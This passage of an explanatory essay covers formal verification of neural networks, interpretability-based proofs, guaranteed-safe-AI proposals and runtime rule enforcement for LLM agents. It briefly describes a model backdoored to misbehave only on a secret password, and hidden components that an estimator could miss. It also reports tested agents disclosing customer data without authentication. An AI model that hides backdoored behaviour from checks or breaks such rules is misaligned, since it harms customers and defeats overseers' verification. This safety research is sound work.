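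The name ResNet can also be misleading about size, since this version has two residual blocks and roughly 100,000 weights, far fewer than FaVeX's largest network. FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its bounds, so a more precise verifier might free more pixels.

A narrower question can also reduce the computation needed. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) let the user choose one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Their program ranks the input values by influence on that mistake, then searches for the largest group of values, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary without causing it. Each call to the verifier halves the remaining range, so an image with 3,072 input values needs only about 12 calls. The proof does not rule out other mistakes.

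FaVeX's largest network was also unusually easy to verify for its size, because researchers had trained it for that purpose. Such training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for similar networks that classify small colour photographs. For changes of up to 2/255 in each input value, one network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier could prove that it classified 66.0% correctly under all permitted changes. For changes of up to 8/255, another network's figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks not trained to be verifiable exceed 95% on the same unaltered images. Even with training for verifiability, 5% of 60,000 verification problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

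### The distance to language models

By 2025 the largest open-weight language models had about a trillion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as FaVeX's largest network. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verification competition includes problems about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of these problems let only one pixel vary. Most ReLUs then probably stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so the verifier has few to split into cases.

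Language models are also harder to verify because they are transformers, networks whose attention layers multiply values that depend on the input and apply exponential functions to them. A verifier can make a ReLU exactly linear by splitting it once into two cases, but no number of splits makes these operations exactly linear. The inputs are sequences of words or word fragments, so there is no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel by at most ε.

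Verifiers can already handle very small transformers. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with two image transformers, one with two layers and one with three. Its designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) is an example of ongoing work on tighter bounds.

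In the competition's language benchmark, the proof does not cover the transformer, which converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes those numbers as input. One such classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated misspellings and paraphrases of each question, then drew the smallest box around the resulting lists of numbers. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

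*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) replaces the transformer with a simpler model. It proves that a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, can compute attention exactly by keeping running totals. It approximates this network with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with numbers attached to its transitions. A statistical test checks whether the automaton is a good enough substitute. The formal guarantee covers only a restricted kind of transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves claims about small circuits inside a transformer, and explicitly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

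None of these methods produces a proved explanation of a decision by a full-size language model. Faster hardware alone is unlikely to change this soon, because explaining a decision about one image already takes an hour for a network tens of thousands of times smaller.

### Do the hardness results rule out proofs of safety?

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the complexity results. It argues that nobody can formally certify an AI system as aligned if alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal claims that a certification procedure can have any two of the following properties but not all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it certifies every aligned one) and tractability (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system).

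For ReLU networks, the computational part of the argument relies on NP-completeness, and so on the widely believed assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. For systems that can carry out any computation, it relies on Rice's theorem from 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

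These results apply to procedures that must work for every system in a class, so they do not rule out a proof about one particular system. For example, despite Rice's theorem, it is possible to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "stop" does so on every input. Similarly, the verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 problems about image classifiers even though the general problem is NP-complete. A developer needs only one system that is proved safe, not a procedure that recognises every safe system. If the verifier fails on one design, the developer can try another that is easier to verify.

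Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a computer could check them all, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten fragments.

The other part of the argument is statistical. A tractable procedure can examine only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might behave like an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a procedure that tests no input in that range cannot tell them apart.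 To be sound, it must reject both, including the aligned one.

This reasoning assumes that the verifier only submits inputs and observes outputs. But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself, so a verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05. That procedure is sound, complete and very fast. Even without reading θ, a verifier that knew the classifier's form could request the output at x = 0.05, which is 1 for the aligned classifier and 0 for the misaligned one.

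In Agarwal's own experiment, a verifier with access to the weights tried to prove that a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs keeps its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. Using interval bounds, it proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the region's area. The proof covers the infinitely many inputs in that square without sampling them. The method failed on larger squares because interval bounds are loose, though Agarwal treats the failure as confirmation of the statistical limit. Each of the 32 ReLUs switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear in each region, so a program could settle the question exactly by checking them all.

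For the same reason, the two parts of the argument are less independent than Agarwal claims. Agarwal says that the statistical limit would remain even if NP-complete problems could be solved quickly. But a fast program could then decide from a ReLU network's weights, without sampling, whether any input violates a linear requirement.

The statistical argument is much stronger against testers who have no access to the weights and know little about how the system works, such as outside evaluators who can use a model only through its public interface. A model could behave well on every prompt except those that contain a secret password, and no realistic number of tests would be likely to find the password. The developer has the weights, so the main obstacle to proving a precisely stated property is the amount of computation required.

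## Does understanding a network's internals make it easier to prove things about?

Most verifiers use only a network's weights and layout, without any description of what the network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer those weights into algorithms that a person could describe, such as "find the largest number and copy it".

Someone who knew the algorithm a network implements might be able to skip many of the cases that a verifier has to check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to grade explanations. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a strong statement about the network. The statements have the form "the network's accuracy over all inputs is at least b", whereas local robustness concerns only the neighbourhood of one input.

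Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a program, given any network of the right type, outputs a number no higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on a particular network. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

Two trivial programs can compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy. One always outputs 0, which is a valid bound and takes almost no computation. The other tries every possible input and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation of the network is useful if it makes it possible to prove a higher bound than the first program with less computation than the second.

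### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to try them all. On average the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

Each network has one attention layer, which gives each of the four numbers a weight and uses those weights to average their contributions. The QK ("query-key") circuit sets the weights, and the OV ("output-value") circuit determines how much each number adds to the score of each possible answer.

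In these networks, the QK circuit gives larger numbers more weight, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The OV circuit mostly copies, so the number 50 raises the score of the answer "50". For the input 50, 20, 49, 7, about 77% of the weight goes to 50, about 23% to 49 and almost none to the others.

This description is not exact. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, the position of a number has a slight effect, and some information about the last number bypasses the attention layer through a direct path. A proof must allow for all of this. Suppose the description implies that the right answer leads by 5 points on some input. If the unexplained parts can change the lead by at most 3 points, the network is still right. If they could change it by 6, the proof must count the input as an error, even if they actually change it by only 0.1.

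Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment "pessimal ablation". Researchers ordinarily ablate a component by switching it off, or replacing its output with an average, to see whether it matters. For a proof, they have to assume that every unexplained part takes its most harmful value, because otherwise the bound might be false.

### What a shorter proof gives up

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

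| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average, which makes an input with four different numbers behave like a blend of simpler inputs. For 50, 20, 49, 7, each simpler input contains the largest number (50), the last number (7) and at most one of the others. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The program therefore only has to check at most 64³ triples of numbers, assuming the worst order for each. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

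A sub-cubic proof cannot go through all the triples. Since numbers well below the largest get little weight, the program assumes the most harmful ones are present instead of checking. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the input as an error. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this rule alone counted about 7% of inputs as errors.

As with interval bounds, a program that takes the worst case of two components separately misses any cancellation between them. The averaging trick reduces this loss by moving the average effect of one component into the other before taking the worst cases, which preserves most of the cancellation. Researchers have to know which components vary little, and along which inputs, to use the trick well.

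The advantage over brute force grows with the size of the input. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and still gave an average bound of 88.4%.

The last column of the table gives a rough measure of understanding by counting the values that a proof has to look up in the network because the explanation does not supply them. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer such values. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that understanding shortens proofs, because looking up a value takes operations, so proof length and the number of lookups are linked almost by definition.

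A better test is to hold the proof strategy fixed and compare networks. Several strategies treat the QK circuit as a single pattern. Networks that fitted this description more closely tended to have higher bounds, but even for the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

Proof length also leaves out the computation and researchers' time needed to find the proof. The sub-cubic program needs a table of how far below the largest number the others must be. The simplest way to compute this table took longer than brute force, though Gross and colleagues expect that it would be easy to speed up.

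### How small errors grow

The scores in the QK circuit come from multiplying four matrices. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score before scaling. After they removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like noise. Its true effect on the difference between two numbers' scores is at most 1.85, about a quarter of what raising a number by 1 adds.

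However, the program has to multiply the leftover matrices together to determine this, which is one of the operations that take a lot of computation and that a shorter proof must avoid. The obvious alternative is to bound the size of each matrix separately and multiply the bounds.

| Method | Bound on the leftover difference |
|---|---|
| multiply the matrices and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| multiply them, then bound how far the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
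| bound the stretch of each matrix, then multiply the bounds | 43 |
| use a cheaper measure of each matrix's size, then multiply | 2,732 |

With a difference of 43, or about six steps, the proof could no longer show that 50 gets more weight than 45. With a difference of 2,732, which is several times larger than the gap between the scores of 0 and 63, it could not show anything about which number gets the most weight.

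Gross and colleagues found a method that gave a bound of 5.7 without multiplying all four matrices. But a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave a bound of 97. Using that version reduced the accuracy they could prove for this network from 64% to 29%.

The bounds grow because a worst-case calculation assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If a hundred independent errors each add or subtract 1 at random, their total is typically about 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the errors partly cancel. If so, better interpretability might not remove the problem, which would probably get worse with each added layer.

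### Tests on other small networks

The networks in the first experiment had no ReLU layers, which hold many of the weights in ordinary transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one such layer. These networks add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

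Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's contribution corresponds to a rectangle under a curve. The sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, which a formula gives exactly. This explanation let them bound the layer's error for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of weights. For the four main frequencies in one network, they proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the relative error, which was actually 3% to 5%.

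These bounds are informative, since a bound of 100% or more would be worthless, but they are more than ten times too high. They also concern how well part of the network matches a formula, not how often the network is right. Yip and colleagues attribute the excess to an incomplete explanation. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and the researchers had no efficient way to calculate how much these errors cancel.

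In another case, two groups of researchers had already published different explanations of the same kind of network. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. One group emphasised that each neuron uses a single type of matrix that represents the rearrangements. The other noticed that neurons respond the same way to whole families of rearrangements, such as all those that move a particular object to a particular place.

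Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined these observations and worked out how the neurons fit together. They wrote a program that uses this explanation to build an idealised copy of the network, in which the right answer leads by the same margin for every input, so one check is enough. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's, and counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

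The program takes the explanation as an input, but the bound it computes is valid even if the explanation is false. A false explanation produces a copy that differs greatly from the real network, which makes the bound weak.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them, and the average proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For most of the others the bound was close to zero. A program based on the families of rearrangements proved nothing useful about any network.

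Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not follow the new explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons that it requires. A popular alternative test, in which researchers change parts of the network and observe the effect, had not exposed the weakness of the earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results were qualitatively the same as before.

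A poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation. The families of rearrangements are real, and the bound may be zero only because the program used harsher worst-case assumptions than necessary. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a program is itself an informal step.

### Using a verifier to check a circuit

Proofs can also help interpretability. Researchers often explain a network's behaviour by naming a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to produce the behaviour. They test the circuit by replacing the outputs of all other components with fixed values (called patching) and comparing the result with the full network on a sample of inputs.

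*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a proof instead of a sample to check that a circuit matches the network. It joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier must then prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount, for any input in a small region around each chosen image. The program starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time as long as the proof succeeds.

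| Images | Sampled circuits that stay accurate throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| runway images | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed to match the network somewhere in the region. The proved circuits always matched, and they needed at most about three more components on average. The networks were small image classifiers, because the method can only handle networks that the verifier can handle.

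Removing components one at a time can leave more of them than necessary. Suppose a network combines its components so that any value appearing twice cancels out. One component computes b, two others both compute a, and the output is b. Removing either copy of a breaks the circuit, so the program would keep all three components, although the one computing b is enough on its own. The same procedure was reliable for the loan because fixing more facts never broke a guarantee, whereas adding a component to a circuit can.

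Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the procedure becomes reliable again if the circuit must also work for every value the patched components could take. Small circuits and the sets of components that block them then determine each other, as abductive and contrastive explanations do.

A proved circuit resembles an abductive explanation, with network components in place of input features. The proof shows that those components are sufficient but not what they compute, so a researcher who wants the algorithm still has to work that out.

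A network can also be built with a useful structure from the start. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. Suppose a decision has a margin of 10 points, and changing each of four features could reduce it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. Changing the first three can reduce the margin by at most 7 in total, so keeping the fourth fixed is enough to guarantee the decision.

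Once the program has ranked the features in this way, it can find a smallest explanation with a number of verifier calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. For an ordinary network, the number of calls can grow exponentially. However, networks that allow this ranking can't learn some simple rules, such as "approve if exactly one of two conditions holds".

### Estimates instead of proofs

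If worst-case assumptions are the obstacle, one response is to drop them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, takes this approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the goal as combining interpretability with verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. These explanations support an estimate of how a network behaves, but they do not have to prove that the estimate is correct.

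ARC compares the program that makes such estimates, a heuristic estimator, to a proof verifier. A verifier takes a statement and a proof and checks the proof, while a heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it and outputs its best estimate of the expression's value. In one example, the expression is a sum of twenty terms, and the estimator counts each unknown term as 4.5, so its first estimate is 90. An argument showing that the first term is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 lowers it to 90. Given such an argument for all twenty terms, the estimator outputs the exact sum.

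An estimator could likewise assume that a network's unexplained errors are independent until someone argues that they are connected. A hundred random errors of size 1 would then add up to about 10 rather than 100, and the estimate would deteriorate more slowly from layer to layer.

The estimate no longer comes with a guarantee, and it can be badly wrong if the errors are connected in a way nobody has noticed. That risk may be acceptable for average accuracy, but it is more worrying for rare failures, especially if someone designed them. For example, the components that detect a secret password might look like noise.

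Researchers have made some progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) concerns simple layered networks with random weights. It is still unknown whether its approach can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise. Trained or deliberately chosen networks are harder, and the paper suggests that an estimator would probably need access to the training or selection process to find the structure that matters.

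### Understanding or compression?

In the calculator example, the proof that avoided checking all sixteen numbers was also the one that explained the result, but a short proof is not always a sign of understanding. Gross and colleagues propose proof quality as a measure of understanding, but they also describe it as a measure of compression, which can differ from understanding.

The cubic proof achieves a bound of 95% mainly by using general facts about attention layers, and it contains almost nothing about how the network finds the largest number. Only some of the shorter proofs, whose bounds are weaker, use an idea like "larger numbers get more attention". Across all the proof strategies, more understanding went with worse bounds, because a more compressed description usually leaves out more of what the network does.

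Even then, the proof does not need the idea in a form a person would recognise. The main pattern in the QK circuit includes a list of 64 values, one for each number. The values rise steadily, so a person reading the list can see that larger numbers get more weight. The proof uses the values as they are, and would be just as short if nobody had noticed the trend. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that an automated search for short proofs could not be expected to reveal it.

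Someone can also understand part of how a network works without having a useful proof about it. For example, they may correctly understand that its neurons respond to families of rearrangements, even though the corresponding bound is zero.

ARC's proposed alternative, surprise accounting, faces a similar difficulty. It adds the information in an explanation to the surprise that remains once one accepts it, both measured in bits. For example, one logical circuit has 256 possible inputs and always outputs "true". If each output were a coin flip, that result would carry 256 bits of surprise. ARC found an explanation that reduces the total to 23 bits. But the total depends on which circuits count as typical, and ARC has not found a principled way to choose them. A low total also doesn't show that a person can follow the explanation.

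A short proof with a strong bound is therefore good evidence that an explanation is accurate and leaves little out. Experiments like those on temporal logic could test whether the explanation helps people. For example, researchers could describe the copying circuit to volunteers and ask which inputs the network is likely to get wrong. Volunteers who understood the description should pick inputs in which all four numbers are very small.

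## What if the specification or the model of the world is wrong?

A bound on a network's accuracy over a fixed set of inputs stays true wherever someone installs the network, but a guarantee about what a machine does in the world is conditional. The system will do what people want if the world model is accurate and the specification expresses what they meant, and a verifier checks neither condition.

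The delivery robot's program cannot refer to people directly. It refers to a variable that the person detector sets. Let "detected" stand for that variable and "near" for the fact that a person really is near. The case for the robot's safety is then a short argument:

1. G(detected → X stopped), which a verifier proves from the program.
2. G(near → detected), which the engineer assumes.
3. Therefore G(near → X stopped).

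If the detector misses someone in a dark coat, the second line is false and the robot keeps driving towards them, although the first line is still true and its certificate passes every check.

The engineer could replace the assumption with a probability. If the detector misses one encounter in a thousand, independently each time, and the robot meets 200 people a day, the chance of at least one miss in a day is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. The proof guarantees that the robot stops in all the other encounters. But the miss rate behind the 18% comes from testing the detector, and a better proof would not reduce it.

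### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide conditional guarantees of this kind. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier may supply a complete proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm.

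They rank possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from their scales.

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| world model | a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
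| specification | a rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | formal rules that combine logic with learned concepts | a complete account of everything people might want |
| verifier | improvised tests | an automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | a proof short enough for people to read |

A proof that people can read is at the top of the verifier scale, but Dalrymple and colleagues do not require one. A few hundred lines of code can check a very long proof, so people need to understand only the checking program. The AI system can also remain uninterpretable, but they say the world model should ideally be understandable, because someone has to judge whether it is correct. Their proposal therefore moves the need for understanding from the network to the world model and the specification. Understanding these may still be hard, since people in experiments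 often misjudged specifications for a simple game.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable, and suggest listing what a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever of the listed actions the person takes. For example, the engineer might assume only that people walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. If the robot needs a second to stop and travels up to a metre in that time, it must start braking when someone is 4 metres away to be sure of stopping before they are within a metre. This assumption is much safer than a prediction, but a robot designed around it would hardly move in a busy corridor.

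A guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps in the model, then it meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000 over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37%. To reach 99%, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000. The bound is cautious, because many modelling errors are harmless. Finding ε is harder, because verification can't measure how often its own model is wrong.

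### Does a world model only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one approach among many but disputes several claims about it. Hatfield-Dodds argues that models have far too many weights to reason about, which is consistent with the limits of current verification tools. The talk also argues that using a world model only moves the safety problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why.

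Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the second objection and reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing, because testing also depends on later conditions resembling the test conditions. But tests take place in the real world, so they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to write down. A tester watching the robot might see it fail to detect the person in the dark coat, while verification would cover this case only if the engineer had put it in the model.

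They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a planner needs only one plan that works and can correct its course along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. The planner's knowledge might also be in a form that no person could audit.

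The dispute is clearest in biology. Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, and says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. Their own, more modest example is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer could prove this without modelling a human body, but the proof would not cover other dangers.

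Defenders of the approach can also point out that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and a backup system that takes over when they do not. The backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions. In the delivery robot, a neural network could choose the route while a ten-line program cuts the motors whenever a laser scanner registers an object within 4 metres. The safety proof would then need to cover only the ten lines and the brakes, however large the network is.

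This design answers the objection about weights much better than the objection about reality, because the proof still assumes that the scanner works. A second sensor helps. If a camera and a scanner each miss one person in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. But independence is another assumption about the world, and a cloud of steam might blind both at once. A monitor that compared the two sensors would not detect this failure, because their readings would agree.

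### The British programme in 2026

Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

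The programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA cancelled a planned phase to develop specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in 2027.

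ARIA does not attribute these changes to any failure of world models. But the new focus makes the modelling problem easier, because much of a program's environment is other software, whose behaviour is exactly defined. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including some on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. A proof about software can still rest on a false premise. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

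Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions. Auditors also need a reason to believe that a proof they receive is about the system they are auditing and not a different one.

### "Authenticate before reading data"

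Formal rules are already easier to apply to agents built on language models. These agents act by calling software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Each call has a name and definite arguments, so a program can record every action exactly, without the errors a camera might introduce.

A typical rule is that the agent must authenticate a customer before reading any data. In LTL, this is (¬read U authenticated) ∨ G ¬read, which means "either the agent does not read data until it has authenticated the customer, or it never reads data". Without the second half, an agent that answered a question about opening hours and ended the conversation would break the rule, because "until" requires authentication to happen eventually.

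A real shop needs a stricter rule, because customers could authenticate as themselves and then ask about someone else's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can link the two actions. In the paper's example, the agent may look up an order only if the order exists and an earlier search by email address found the customer who owns it.

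Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can refer to particular orders and moments. In simplified form, the result is:

∀t, o: lookup(t, o) → ∃s < t: identify(s) ∧ result(s) = owner(o)

This means "for every time t at which the agent looks up an order o, there is an earlier time s at which it identified a customer, and that customer owns o". Agent-C then enforces the rule on each tool call:

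1. The language model proposes a call, such as looking up a particular order.
2. Agent-C retrieves any facts that the rule mentions, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and asks a logic solver whether the extended record is consistent with the rule.
4. If it is, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call before it has any effect and has the model generate another.

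Agent-C can rewind the generation to the start of the faulty call if the model's weights are public, but it has to send the whole request again if the model is available only through a company's servers. If the model keeps generating forbidden calls, Agent-C eventually stops retrying and records an error for the model to take into account.

In one test, a customer wanted to return a camera. An agent whose safeguard was a second language model looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer, a step that Agent-C required. Across the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed while complying from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed while complying from 66.1% to 70.6%. The perfect compliance scores mainly confirm that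 Agent-C works as designed, since it is meant to block every call that breaks a rule. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have made the agents less useful.

### Checking assumptions and planning ahead

A rule can fail because the agent breaks it or because the environment does not behave as the rule's author expected. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) separate these cases by writing each rule as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Their system, ContrAgent, turns each part into a small automaton that tracks the agent's actions. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent blocks the action but doesn't count it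 as a violation by the agent.

This makes some premises of a guarantee checkable while the system runs. But ContrAgent can check only what appears in the record of events. If the policy service returned a limit of £500 in the correct format when the true limit was £50, the automaton could not detect the error.

Blocking also works only for safety properties, because it can stop an agent from doing something but can't make it act. For example, it can't make an agent read a file back after writing to it, to confirm that the change succeeded. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the language model write a plan before it calls any tools. The plan is a diagram of steps and conditions, and a verifier checks that every route through it obeys the rules, including rules about later steps. In one example, the verifier rejects a plan for cancelling a flight booking because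 the agent would not check whether the customer had already flown. A monitor also checks each call as it happens, in case the agent departs from the plan.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks and recorded no violations. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | No safeguard | Best of three other safeguards | SOTERIA |
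|---|---|---|---|
| airline bookings | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| retail orders | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

For the file and document tasks in the last row, SOTERIA prevented violations, but the agent finished fewer tasks overall than it did without a safeguard. Without one, it finished 30.2%, counting tasks in which it broke rules.

The guarantee also assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate. SOTERIA stops if a tool returns a result that contradicts its description. This catches some errors, but only after the tool has acted.

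### When a translation changes the meaning

Someone has to translate a company's policy into formal rules before a program can enforce it. Suppose they translate "authenticate before reading data" as G(read → F authenticated). The formula is well-formed, but it only requires authentication at the same time as each read or later. An agent could obey it by disclosing a customer's address and authenticating the customer afterward.

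Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for language-model agents, consider translation into formal language the main bottleneck. They cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which language models translate descriptions of planning tasks into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). GPT-4o produced correctly written PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations preserved the meaning of the original description. The best specially trained model preserved it in 34.2% of translations.

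These figures show that correct grammar is poor evidence of correct meaning. They may not apply to current systems, though, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models are now available. In addition, the benchmark tests descriptions of a starting situation and a goal, not safety rules. The newer models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested did better with LTL formulas, although people still had to check the results.

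Checking a specification takes work even for experts. He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules for three benchmarks, then spent a few hours on each, reviewing the drafts against the policy clause by clause. The final sets contained 24, 33 and 41 formulas. Yet when they audited their experimental results, they found rules that were still wrong or missing, and corrected them. Their record of zero violations therefore means that no agent broke the final rules, which may still contain errors.

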